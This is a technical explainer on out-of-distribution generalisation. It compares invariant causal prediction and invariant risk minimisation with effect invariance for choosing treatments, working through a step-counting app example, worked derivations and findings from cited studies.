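# Invariant treatment effects as a weaker basis for out-of-distribution generalisation

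## Environments, treatment effects and invariance

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the problem of making a model or decision rule work in a setting where the data follow a different distribution from the data used to develop it. For example, a hospital may adopt a dosing rule that researchers developed at other hospitals. One family of methods looks for a relationship that stays the same across several training settings and assumes that it will also hold in the next one. The best-known are invariant causal prediction (ICP), which tests sets of variables for a stable relationship with the outcome, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which trains a model towards one. Both look for stability in how the outcome depends on its predictors. Someone who only has to choose a treatment may need a weaker form of stability, because the effect of a treatment can stay the same across settings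 even when the outcome does not.

The running example is a phone app that encourages walking. Several times a day, the app either sends a prompt to take a short walk or sends nothing. In *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023) analysed data from HeartSteps, a real app of this kind that 37 adults used for 42 days. They kept the 27 people who had interacted with the app at all and treated each one as a separate environment.

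An environment is a setting in which data arise, with its own distribution of the variables. An environment is a user in the app example and usually a hospital in medicine. The covariates X are what the app observes before it decides whether to send a prompt: location, time of day and recent step counts. The hidden variable U, such as a sore knee, affects walking, but the app does not observe it. The treatment T is 1 if the app sends a prompt and 0 if it does not, and the outcome Y is the number of steps in the next half hour. A policy π assigns a probability of treatment to each covariate value. Examples are "prompt at home, never at work" and deciding by coin flip. X and U come first, then the app observes X and picks T according to π, and then Y follows from X, U and T.

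### What the prompt itself does

The central quantity is the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the mean difference in outcome between treatment and no treatment among units with the same covariate values. When the app randomises its prompts given X, the CATE in environment e is

τₑ(x) = Eₑ[Y | X = x, T = 1] − Eₑ[Y | X = x, T = 0],

where Eₑ is the average in that environment. For a user at home, this is the mean step count after a prompt minus the mean step count after silence.

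Without randomisation, the same subtraction can give a badly wrong estimate. If the app sent prompts whenever the phone sensed that its owner had just stood up, steps would be higher after prompts even if nobody read them. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) illustrates this selection bias with marijuana and longevity. If marijuana smokers also drink more, they die younger on average than non-smokers, even if marijuana has no effect on lifespan.

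Let Y(1) be the number of steps a user would take at a given moment with a prompt, and Y(0) the number without one. Only one of the two is ever observed. The causal effect at x is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over moments with X = x. Data from prompted moments give the average of Y(1) over those moments only, and they may be unusual. If a coin flip decides whether to send a prompt, T is independent of Y(0) and Y(1) given X, so the prompted moments at home are a representative sample of all moments at home, including those when the user has sore knees. Their mean estimates the mean of Y(1) at home, the mean of the unprompted moments estimates that of Y(0), and the difference estimates the causal effect. The probability of a prompt can differ between home and work, as long as it is never 0 or 1, because we only compare moments at the same location. The covariates must precede the treatment. If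 X included the step count itself, for example, we would be comparing prompted and unprompted moments with the same step count, and the difference would be zero whatever the prompts did.

Atluri (2026), in *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*, analysed a large trial of this kind, in which 108 cardiac rehabilitation patients had a 25% chance of receiving a text at each of four times a day, for a total of 70,552 randomisations. The analysis looked for effect modifiers, variables that change the size of the treatment effect. Among Apple Watch wearers in the first month, the factor by which texts multiplied step counts was 1.27 times as large for patients under 65 as for older patients. Among Fitbit wearers, it was 0.94 times as large. This difference between devices could be an effect that varies between environments, or it could be chance,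 since the confidence intervals overlap.

Randomisation balances the hidden variable between prompted and silent moments of one user, but it does not make the variable's distribution the same across users. Suppose a prompt at home adds 80 steps when a person is rested and none when the person is tired. A user who is rested three quarters of the time has a CATE of 60 at home, and one who is rested a quarter of the time has a CATE of 20. Both are correct causal effects, but neither applies to the other user.

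### How a new user can differ

The invented numbers below describe four users. The covariate is location alone, and each cell with two numbers gives home first, then work.

| User | Share of moments at home | Mean steps, no prompt | Mean steps, prompt | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 200 / 300 | 260 / 290 | +60 / −10 |
| Ben | 80% | 200 / 300 | 260 / 290 | +60 / −10 |
| Cara | 80% | 500 / 600 | 560 / 590 | +60 / −10 |
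| Dev | 80% | 200 / 300 | 190 / 360 | −10 / +60 |

Ann and Ben differ by covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the covariates. They behave identically within each location, but Ben is at home more. This difference alone raises the average effect of prompting at every opportunity from 4 steps for Ann (0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 10) to 46 for Ben. Ben's figure can be calculated by reweighting Ann's data to match Ben's location record, without any step counts from Ben. Many authors use the term covariate shift only when, as here, the distribution of the outcome given the covariates stays fixed. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes this as the natural assumption where the covariates cause the outcome.

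Ben and Cara differ by conditional shift, a change in the outcome or the effect given the covariates. Cara takes 300 more steps than Ben in every cell. Dev also differs from Ben by conditional shift, but this shift is more damaging for the app because prompts work for Dev where they backfire for Ben, and vice versa. Reweighting by location corrects neither shift.

Conditional shift seems to be common. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that changes in the outcome given the covariates were the most common kind of natural shift in five tabular datasets, although machine-learning research had concentrated on covariate shift. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) found that adjusting for observed covariates did not account for the differences in treatment effects between 65 sites in two social science replication projects.

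A model fitted to pooled data can make errors that more data will not fix. If we pool equal numbers of silent moments from Ann and Cara, most of the home moments are Cara's, so the pooled mean at home is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 500 = 440 steps. Most of the work moments are Ann's, and the pooled mean at work is 360. The pooled model therefore predicts more walking at home than at work, although both women walk more at work. For Ben it predicts 440 steps at home, where the true number is 200. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, produced the same reversal in a simulation by shifting the mean of a hidden variable between environments. The outcome rose with the covariate within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data sloped downwards. IRM and two other methods designed to generalise to new environments behaved similarly in the simulation.

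### Why causal mechanisms should be stable

Structural equations give a precise way to talk about what an environment changes. Each variable gets one equation, which computes it from its direct causes and some random noise. For the step count this might be

Y := f(X, U, T, ε),

where ε is noise and the sign := marks a direction: changing the right-hand side changes Y, and changing Y leaves the right-hand side alone. Location has its own equation, perhaps with work schedule and mood on the right, and the policy is the equation for T. An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the others as they were. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, follows the usual practice of treating each environment as a set of such interventions, with the assumption, called modularity, that no environment touches the equation for Y or the distribution of its noise.

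Under that assumption something has to stay put. If Ann changes jobs, the equation for her location changes, and there is no obvious reason why her legs should respond differently to being at work. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the thought into a condition that data can contradict. Let S be a set of variables and X_S their values. The condition is full invariance: for every pair of environments e and e′,

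Pₑ(Y | X_S) = Pₑ′(Y | X_S).

The whole distribution of the outcome given those variables is the same everywhere, its spread and its tails as well as its mean. (For the app, either every user gets the same policy or T belongs among the conditioning variables. Otherwise the condition could fail merely because one user received more prompts.)

If S contains all the direct causes of Y, full invariance follows almost directly from modularity. Once the causes are fixed, only the noise can vary, and it has the same distribution in every environment. If S omits a direct cause, an environment can change the distribution of that cause and so change the distribution of Y given S. If S includes a consequence of Y, such as heart rate after the walk, a new brand of watch can alter the relationship even though nobody walks any differently. Peters and colleagues show the pattern in gene-knockout data. The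 activity of one gene varied more in the experiments with interventions than in those without, but its distribution no longer differed significantly given the activity of a second gene. Other pairs of genes failed the same check.

The weak point is the assumption that the environment does not intervene on the outcome. Peters and colleagues think one can often verify this in applications, and that seems fair where an experimenter knocks out named genes. It is much less plausible when the environments are people. Cara walks more than Ben in both places for reasons that are not in X, so neither location nor the empty set gives full invariance. A richer set of covariates might restore it, if the app could record whatever makes Cara walk. Invariance can also fail when the environment does not act on the outcome directly. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*,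 keep the equation for the outcome fixed in every environment and point out that the outcome's distribution given the observed covariates can still shift, because the distribution of U does.

### Predicting the steps or choosing the prompt

So far, "working in a new environment" has covered two different goals. One is to predict the outcome, such as how many steps Ben will take in the next half hour. The other is to choose the treatment, such as whether the app should send Ben a prompt now.

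A predictive model has to get the level of the outcome right, so one that is 240 steps off has failed. Any variable that carries information about the outcome may help, whether or not it causes the outcome. Reddy and colleagues discuss a benchmark of 16 tabular datasets in which models that used every available covariate beat models restricted to causal ones, in both new and familiar environments. They attribute the result to hidden variables, for which the extra covariates act as partial proxies.

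Choosing a treatment is a comparison, and much of the outcome cancels out of it. Let mₑ(x) be the mean outcome without treatment at covariate value x; it is the main effect, the part of the expected outcome that does not depend on the treatment. The value of a policy in environment e, meaning the mean outcome if the app follows it, is then

Vₑ(π) = Eₑ[mₑ(X)] + Eₑ[π(X) τₑ(X)],

where π(X) is the probability of a prompt. The policy appears only in the second term. Prompting at home and never at work raises Ben's average from 220 steps to 268 and Cara's from 520 to 568, a gain of 48 for each, and for both of them it beats every other rule based on location. The 300 steps that separate them ruin a prediction and make no difference to the choice. For Dev the same rule costs 8 steps on average, since for Dev it is the effect that has shifted.

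The pooled data from Ann and Cara also predict treatment effects better than they predict step counts. If the app prompts both women with the same probability, the pooled means are 500 steps at home and 350 at work after a prompt, and 440 and 360 without one. The differences, +60 and −10, equal Ben's effects, even though the same model predicts more than double Ben's actual steps at home.

The example is constructed so that Ann, Ben and Cara share the same treatment effects. Full invariance given location still fails among them, yet one rule is best for all three. Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) propose a condition called effect invariance, which requires only that the CATE given some set of covariates be the same in every environment. The question is whether this condition is enough for choosing treatments well in a new environment, or whether full invariance is needed.

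## How invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimisation work

ICP turns full invariance into a search over sets of variables. Peters and colleagues designed it to find the direct causes of an outcome from data collected in several environments. It has three steps:

1. For every subset S of the measured variables, test at significance level α (say 5%) whether the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in all environments.
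2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Report the variables that appear in every subset kept.

Suppose the walking app sends no prompts and records location, rain, and heart rate at the end of each half hour. Location and rain affect walking in the same way for every user, and walking raises the heart rate. Users differ in how much time they spend at home, how often it rains where they live, and which watch measures their heart rate. With enough data, the test rejects seven of the eight subsets. The empty set fails because people who are at home more have a different overall distribution of steps. Location alone and rain alone each leave out a cause that varies between users, and every set containing heart rate fails because the watches differ. Only {location, rain} passes, so ICP reports those two variables. If the app also recorded phone case colour, {location, rain, colour}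 would pass too, and step 3 would remove colour.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every reported variable is a direct cause of Y. Let S* be the set of direct causes and Ŝ the reported set. If no environment acts on Y itself, S* satisfies full invariance, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the test accepts S*, it is one of the sets that ICP intersects, and an intersection cannot contain a variable that one of its members lacks. Therefore

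P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ P(the test accepts S*) ≥ 1 − α.

With 20 variables there are more than a million subsets to test, and each further variable doubles the number. The significance level α still needs no correction for multiple testing, because only the test of S* has to be correct. Wrongly accepting another set can remove variables from the intersection but cannot add any.

ICP relies on the assumption that no environment acts on Y, directly or through a hidden variable, and Cara's extra 300 steps violate it. If no recorded variable accounts for those steps, every set fails the test and ICP has no sets to intersect. This result is evidence against the assumption, because it would have probability at most α if the assumption held. A worse outcome is that S* fails while another set happens to pass, because ICP may then report a variable that is not a cause.

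Peters and colleagues give two tests for linear models. The faster one fits a single regression of Y on X_S to the pooled data and takes the residuals, the part of Y that the regression leaves unexplained. It rejects S if the residuals' mean or variance in one environment differs significantly from that in the others. The slower one leaves out each environment in turn, fits the regression to the rest, and checks the predictions for the environment left out. Both tests check only some features of the distribution, so they can miss some violations. This does not weaken the guarantee, since S* should also pass a less demanding test.

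ICP has this guarantee, but it often returns an empty set. Suppose the chance of rain at home is the same for every user, and so is the chance of rain at work. Location alone then passes the test, because the omitted variable, rain, has the same distribution for every user at each location, and the intersection shrinks to location. If all users also spend the same share of their time at home, the empty set passes too, and ICP returns no variables. Near-duplicate variables can also remove a cause from the intersection. If the phone also logs the Wi-Fi network, which nearly duplicates location, a moderate sample may not be enough to reject {network, rain}, and location drops out.

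### What invariance identifies

Patel showed that, with unlimited data, the sets that pass the invariance test are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its consequences. Besides modularity, this result requires two conditions on how the environments differ. Parent activation means that, for every set omitting a direct cause of Y, the distribution of Y given that set differs between at least two environments. Descendant activation means the same for every set that includes a direct or indirect consequence of Y.

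So sets other than the direct causes of Y can also be invariant. Phone colour can be added to the direct causes without losing invariance, because once the direct causes are fixed, a variable that is not a consequence of Y gives no further information about Y. The direct causes are the smallest invariant set, and ICP recovers them by intersecting the invariant sets.

The two activation conditions come close to assuming the conclusion, and Patel does not derive them from much weaker assumptions. It is still useful to separate them, because each can fail without the other. Rain that falls equally often on everyone breaks parent activation, and identical watches could break descendant activation. Parent activation can fail even when every cause varies, if the effects cancel or level off. In Patel's simulations, recovery of the direct causes (measured as overlap with the true set, where 1 is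 perfect) fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and then to 0.03 as parent activation weakened and then failed. ICP's answer approached the empty set, which is a safe error because the empty set contains no false causes.

Invariant causal prediction can also fail to identify any causes when the sample is small. One simulation had 1,000 variables, of which four were direct causes, and a preliminary screen cut the list to ten. At a sample size of 500, the test accepted an average of 25 of the 210 four-variable sets, and often a single variable too, so the intersection was empty. At 2,000, it accepted four of the 210 and no single variables, and the intersection contained no false causes. Lasso regression, a standard method for selecting predictors, found all four causes in the pooled data but also selected six other variables. These are averages over only eight runs.

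The guarantee also requires a test that rejects S* no more often than α, which is hard to build for nonlinear relationships. Patel tried several designs at a nominal rate of 5%. In a linear simulation, one wrongly rejected the true causes in 49% of runs and another did so in every run. This happens because environments that differ a lot, which should be the most informative, have covariates in different ranges. A test can reject because of this difference even when the outcome given the covariates has not changed. The design Patel chose had error rates of 6% to 9%, but it detected only 28% of cases in which a consequence of Y had been added to the true causes.

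### Learning a stable representation

ICP needs measured variables that could plausibly be causes, so it is of little use for photographs, where no single pixel determines whether an animal is a cow. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) consider a classifier that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels in deserts, and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the link between background and label varies, while the link between the animal's shape and the label does not. IRM is meant to use this difference without a list of candidate causes.

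The model has two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a predictor w turns the features into a prediction. Let Rₑ be the average loss in environment e. IRM solves

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: in every training environment e, no other predictor on top of Φ has a lower loss Rₑ than w.

This is a two-level problem, because checking each constraint requires solving another minimisation. If Φ retains the background, the best predictor for one country gives grass more weight than the best predictor for the other, so no single w satisfies both constraints. Dropping the background from Φ removes the conflict. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, minimises the same sum without the constraints.

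Under squared loss, the best prediction from features Φ(X) = h is the mean of Y given those features. One w can be best everywhere only if this mean is the same everywhere:

Eₑ[Y | Φ(X) = h] = Eₑ′[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for every pair of environments and every h that occurs in both. This is already a weaker demand than full invariance, since the spread and the tails of the outcome may differ between environments. It is still a demand on the level of the outcome, however, so Cara's extra steps defeat IRM as well as ICP.

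Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with one causal and one spurious feature:

X₁ := noise with variance σ²
Y := X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and X₂ is a consequence of Y. The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Least-squares regression gives these coefficients:

| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
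| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ is stable. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both environments gives the pooled regression X₁/16 + 15X₂/16, which has a mean squared error of 0.92 in the first environment and 0.96 in the second. The regression on X₁ alone has errors of 10 and 20, so including the spurious feature X₂ greatly reduces the training error. But in a new environment with σ² = 0.1, the pooled regression has an error of 0.88, compared with 0.1 for X₁ alone. If a new environment fixed X₂ at one million, the pooled regression would be off by more than 900,000.

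ICP selects no variables in this example. Even {X₁} fails its invariance test, because the variance of Y given X₁ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. IRM accepts X₁, because the mean of Y given X₁ is the same in both.

### The gradient penalty

The two-level problem is too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues propose an approximation called IRMv1. It treats the whole network Φ as the model and multiplies its output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1:

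minimise Σₑ ( Rₑ(Φ) + λ · [slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) in w, at w = 1]² ) over Φ.

If the slope is zero, scaling the predictions up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. A positive slope means the predictions are too large there, and a negative slope means they are too small. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the average loss.

In the linear example, taking half the squared error as the loss, the slope for a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ works out as

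σ² · [(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b².

For the pooled regression, the slope is +0.29 at σ² = 10 and −0.29 at σ² = 20. The two slopes cancel in the pooled data, so ordinary training does not correct them, but their squares do not cancel. The slope can be zero at both values of σ² only if b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. With a = 0 the predictor always outputs zero and has a higher loss, so the solution is X₁ alone. The objective ranks X₁ above the pooled regression only when the penalty weight λ exceeds about 82.

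Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, while IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A perfect classifier that ignored colour would score 75% on both. The result made IRM popular, but the experiment suits it unusually well because there is only one spurious feature and it varies between the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues also used test accuracy to choose IRMv1's settings, which they did not do for ordinary training.

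### Why IRM can accept the wrong features

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, stability across the training environments extends to new ones if there are enough sufficiently different environments. They left the nonlinear case open. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed how many environments are needed in a model where the label y is +1 or −1. The invariant features have the same relationship to y in every environment, while the relationship between the environmental features and y changes. To guarantee that IRM with linear models finds the best predictor based on the invariant features, there must be more training environments than environmental features.

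A combination of unstable features can look stable. For example, two environmental features might each have variance 1. In environment A, the first has mean 2y and the second has mean 0. In environment B, the first has mean 0 and the second has mean y. The first plus twice the second then has mean 2y and variance 5 in both environments, so the same classifier is best in both and IRM's constraint holds. IRM will include this combination because it improves the predictions. In a third environment where the first feature has mean −2y and the second has mean 0, the combination has mean −2y and favours the wrong label. Training on that environment as well would expose the problem, but photographs may have thousands of environmental features and come from only a handful of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also construct predictors that satisfy the constraint using environmental features alone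 and can have lower error in the training environments than the best invariant predictor.

For nonlinear models, they construct a representation that looks invariant on the training data but is not. They draw a ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment, large enough to hold nearly all of its data. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them. The gradient penalty is almost zero because the training data rarely fall outside the balls. Data from a new environment some distance away fall almost entirely outside them, where the model behaves like one from ordinary training. If the environmental features also reverse their relationship to the label strongly enough, the model is wrong more than 97% of the time, up to a small correction. The theorem proves that such a model exists and scores well on the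 penalised objective, so a good score does not guarantee that a model will generalise to new environments. It does not prove that training would find this model.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a problem that arises even with unlimited data and very simple inputs. It comes from the step in which IRMv1 replaces an arbitrary predictor w with a single number. The label is +1 or −1 and the input is two noisy copies of it. The first copy is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The second is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test environment. An invariant model should use only the first copy. The losses, again half the squared error, were:

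| Method | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with any predictor w | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with w a single number | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified version of IRM, which IRMv1 approximates, relies on the unstable copy even more than ordinary training does. Suppose the model predicts a when both copies are +1, and b when the first is +1 and the second is −1, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. The full version of IRM requires the mean label to be the same across environments for each value of the prediction, which forces a = b. The simplified version only requires that rescaling all the predictions together cannot lower the loss in either environment. Both a = b = 0.8 and a = 0.96, b = 0.29 meet this condition, the second because the errors for the two kinds of input offset each other. Minimising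 the training loss then leads to the second solution, which has the lower loss.

Adding more environments does not solve this. The slope is a linear function of the second copy's error rate, so if it is zero at two error rates, it is zero at all of them. Kamath and colleagues confirm that the simplified version still yields the same predictor when any number of environments with error rates below 28% are added. When they trained neural networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, so the failure was milder in practice than in theory.

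Kamath and colleagues also show that exact invariance is fragile. With error rates of 25% for the first copy and 10%, 20% and 30% for the second, the simplified version finds the right predictor. Changing the rates by half a percentage point or less, as sampling noise might, leaves only the predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 avoids this by using a finite λ, but they know of no principled way to choose its value.

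### Repairs since 2025

Researchers have since tried to repair the penalty. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, start from a bound. If a model's total training loss is at most δ, the squared slope of its loss in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. This holds because a smooth function that is never negative cannot be steep where it is close to zero. Any model that fits the training data well therefore has a small penalty, whichever features it uses. A large network can fit almost any training data, and spurious features help it do so when the training environments are similar.

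A test of IRMv1 used a linear model with five causal features, whose correct weights are 1, and five spurious features, whose correct weights are 0. The environments differed in their noise level. IRMv1's mean squared error on the causal weights was 0.49 with noise levels of 0.2 and 2, 0.80 with 0.2 and 1, and 1.42 with 0.2 and 0.6. The last error is larger than the error from setting every causal weight to zero.

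Their repair simulates more varied environments. It squares the slope for each example before averaging, so that a weighted combination of the environments' penalties equals the penalty in a weighted mixture of their data. Allowing some negative weights simulates environments more extreme than any in the training data. One version minimises the penalty for the worst combination, which cut the three errors to 0.22, 0.22 and 1.01. The method still fails when the environments are nearly alike. A second version penalises the variance of the new penalty between environments. Its average test accuracy on four image datasets was 69.3%, compared with 68.2% for IRMv1 and 48.4% for ordinary training. Nearly all of the lead over ordinary training comes from two datasets with artificial colouring. On PACS, one of the other two, ordinary training scored 76.7%, IRMv1 75.5% and the second version 75.9%.

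In Patel's simulation with 1,000 variables, a linear version of IRMv1 did even worse. It selected four variables, none of them a direct cause, and larger samples did not help.

IRM can also make the opposite mistake and discard features that are stable and useful. *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) calls this over-invariance. A model may keep only enough invariant features to predict the training labels, but need the others in a new environment. IRM scored below ordinary training on five of six drug-discovery tasks that required predictions for unfamiliar assays or molecules, though most of the gaps were small relative to the variation between runs. The clearest gap was on a task with new molecular scaffolds, where IRM scored 60.4 and ordinary training 63.5 on a scale where 50 is chance.

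*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account of the same problem. A representation can generalise to every environment only if it preserves all the information in the input about the invariant features. Methods such as IRM add constraints that would be sufficient for generalisation with enough varied environments. With only a few, the constraints may remove information that the model needs, and nobody can verify that they are sufficient. Vuong and colleagues argue that this is why such methods do not consistently beat ordinary training.

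Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, DivIL, which adds a second objective to the invariance penalty. The model must give similar representations to two altered copies of the same example and different representations to different examples, which encourages it to retain detail. On Colored MNIST, this raised IRM's test accuracy from 65.3% to 66.4%, within the variation between runs. The gain was larger when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On text from unfamiliar sources, accuracy was 54.7% with ordinary training, 55.5% with IRM and 59.2% with DivIL. The added objective reached 57.1% without any invariance penalty, so much of the improvement over IRM did not depend on invariance.

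## A case where no outcome distribution is stable but the treatment effect is

More environments or a better penalty can fix some failures of ICP and IRM, but neither helps if the observed variables have no stable relationship with the outcome. Saengkyongam and colleagues open their paper with a small model where no such relationship exists but the treatment effect is the same in every environment. The model is simple enough that we can calculate what each method does with it.

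There are two environments, e = 1 and e = −1, and four equations:

U := ε_U
X := e·U + ε_X
T := 1 if 1 + X + ε_T > 0, and 0 otherwise
Y := 2e + X + U + T·(1 + X) + ε_Y

The noise terms ε are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). X is observed and U is hidden.

In the walking app, the two environments could be two users, where X is how active the user has been today compared with an average day and U is how rested the user is. Rest adds steps for both users. The first user is more active on rested days (X = U + noise). The second has a job that involves a lot of walking, so they are usually tired on active days (X = −U + noise). The term 2e is a difference in level, like Cara's extra steps. With the same X, U and T, the first user walks 4 units more than the second.

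The environment therefore affects the outcome in two ways. It shifts the outcome directly, and it changes what X indicates about the hidden variable.

### The expected outcomes

The treatment depends only on X and independent noise, so T is independent of U given X. The difference between the treated and untreated mean outcomes at the same x is therefore a causal effect. The probability of treatment varies with x, from 2% at x = −3 to 84% at x = 0, but is never 0 or 1.

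To find the mean outcome given X and T, we need the mean of U given X. Both are normal with mean zero, so this is the regression line

Eₑ[U | X = x] = x · Cov(U, X) / Var(X) = ex/2,

because the covariance is e and the variance of X is e² + 1 = 2. Substituting this into the equation for Y gives

Eₑ[Y | X = x, T = t] = 2e + x + ex/2 + t(1 + x).

| | e = 1 | e = −1 | e = 1, at x = 1 | e = −1, at x = 1 |
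|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 2 + 1.5x | −2 + 0.5x | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Treatment | 3 + 2.5x | −1 + 1.5x | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect | 1 + x | 1 + x | 2 | 2 |

The effect is the same because neither e nor U multiplies T in the last equation, so everything that varies between the environments cancels in the subtraction.

With or without treatment, the mean outcome at X = x is higher by 4 + x in the first environment than in the second. Subtracting each environment's average outcome would remove the 4 but leave the x, so it would not restore full invariance. The remaining gap comes from the hidden variable, because a high X is a sign of rest in one environment and of tiredness in the other.

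### ICP rejects every set

ICP can condition on X, on T, on both or on neither. The distribution of X is the same in both environments, normal with mean 0 and variance 2, because changing the sign of U does not change its distribution. T depends on X in the same way in both, so the joint distribution of X and T is also the same. The two environments' mean outcomes given any set of these variables therefore differ by 4 plus the mean of X given that set:

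| Conditioning set | Mean outcome at e = 1 minus mean outcome at e = −1 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| {T} | 4.54 if treated, 2.62 if untreated |
| {X} | 4 + x |
| {X, T} | 4 + x |

No subset of {X, T} gives a stable distribution of Y, so with enough data ICP rejects all four. Peters and colleagues treat this as an empty answer. The guarantee against false causes still holds, but ICP misses X and T, which are direct causes of Y. More data from these environments would only make the rejections more certain.

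Peters and colleagues suggest an extension for cases where some environments act on the outcome. If at most V environments do so, ICP can accept any set that is invariant across all but V of them, without knowing which ones to leave out. This does not help here because, with two environments and V = 1, only one environment remains, and every set, including the empty set, is trivially invariant across a single environment. The intersection is therefore empty again. The extension could work with many environments if most of them had the same outcome equation, but not if every user had a different level.

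### IRM has no solution

IRM still fails here, even though it needs only a stable mean and can use any function of X and T as a feature, not just the four sets above. The derivation below is new and does not come from the papers on IRM or effect invariance.

Let F be any features computed from X and T. Once we know X, the treatment carries no further information about U, so the mean of U given F is e/2 times the mean of X given F. The mean outcome given F is then

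Eₑ[Y | F] = 2e + (1 + e/2) · E[X | F] + E[T(1 + X) | F].

The expectations on the right need no subscript, because X and T have the same joint distribution in both environments. Subtracting the mean for e = −1 from the mean for e = 1 leaves

4 + E[X | F].

For one predictor to be optimal in both environments, this difference must be zero with probability 1. E[X | F] would then have to equal −4, and so would its average over F, which is E[X]. But E[X] is 0, so no features meet IRM's constraint, however complicated the network that computes them. Ignoring X and T entirely also fails, because the overall mean outcome is 3.11 in one environment and −0.89 in the other.

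This argument assumes that the predictor on top of the features may include an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. Without one, every linear predictor on features that are always zero predicts zero, so all of them perform equally well and the constraint holds trivially. Arjovsky and colleagues point out this loophole and add that the resulting predictor is not truly invariant unless the mean outcome is zero.

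The simplified version of IRM, in which w is a single number, does have a useful solution here. For predictions f(X, T) and squared error, its condition is that E[f²] = Eₑ[fY] for both values of e. The right-hand sides are equal only if E[f · (4 + X)] = 0. With unlimited data and no restriction on f, the predictor with the lowest error that satisfies these conditions is approximately

f(x, t) = −1.78 + 0.56x + t(1 + x).

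At x = 1, this predicts −1.22 without treatment and 0.78 with it. Both predictions are about 4.7 too low in the first environment and 0.3 too high in the second, but the difference between them is 2, which is the correct effect. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both environments gives x + t(1 + x), which predicts 1 and 3. These predictions are 2.5 too low in the first environment and 2.5 too high in the second, but they also differ by the correct effect of 2.

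As with the pooled data from Ann and Cara, this depends on both environments assigning treatment in the same way. Suppose instead that, at x = 1, 90% of units received treatment in the first environment and 10% in the second. With equal numbers of units from each, the pooled mean would be 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.0 for treated units and 0.1 × 3.5 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −1.0 for untreated ones. The apparent effect would be 6, three times the true effect. Subtracting within each environment would still give 2 in both.

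Arjovsky and colleagues exclude environments like these from their theory. They allow the variance of the outcome's noise to change between environments, but not the mean of the outcome given its direct causes, which here differs by 4. They limit changes to the outcome's equation because arbitrary changes would make prediction impossible. This reason is weaker when the goal is to choose a treatment.

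### What the stable effect is worth

Treatment helps when 1 + x is positive, so the best rule based on X is to treat when x exceeds −1. The gain from any rule π over never treating is E[π(X)(1 + X)]. This gain is the same in both environments because X has the same distribution in both.

| Rule | Share treated | Gain over never treating |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 100% | 1.00 |
| The rule that produced the data | 72% | 1.11 |
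| Treat when x > −1 | 76% | 1.20 |

For the last rule, the gain is the mean of 1 + X counting only its positive values. Since 1 + X is normal with mean 1 and variance 2, this is

Φ(1/√2) + √2 · φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76 + 0.44 = 1.20,

where Φ and φ are now the standard normal distribution function and density. Always treating gains less because it includes the 24% of units with x below −1, who lose 0.83 on average.

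The average effect without covariates is also the same in both environments, at 1, so the empty set, like {X}, is effect-invariant in this model. However, the empty set only supports the choice between treating everyone and treating no one, and conditioning on X adds the last 0.20.

The best rule raises the mean outcome from 2 to 3.20 in the first environment and from −2 to −0.80 in the second. Someone who had only covariate records from a new environment could calculate the gain, assuming that the effect was still 1 + x, but not the resulting mean outcome. The two existing environments have the same covariate distribution, so even someone who knew that the new environment was a copy of one of them could not tell which from the records, and would not know whether to expect 3.20 or −0.80.

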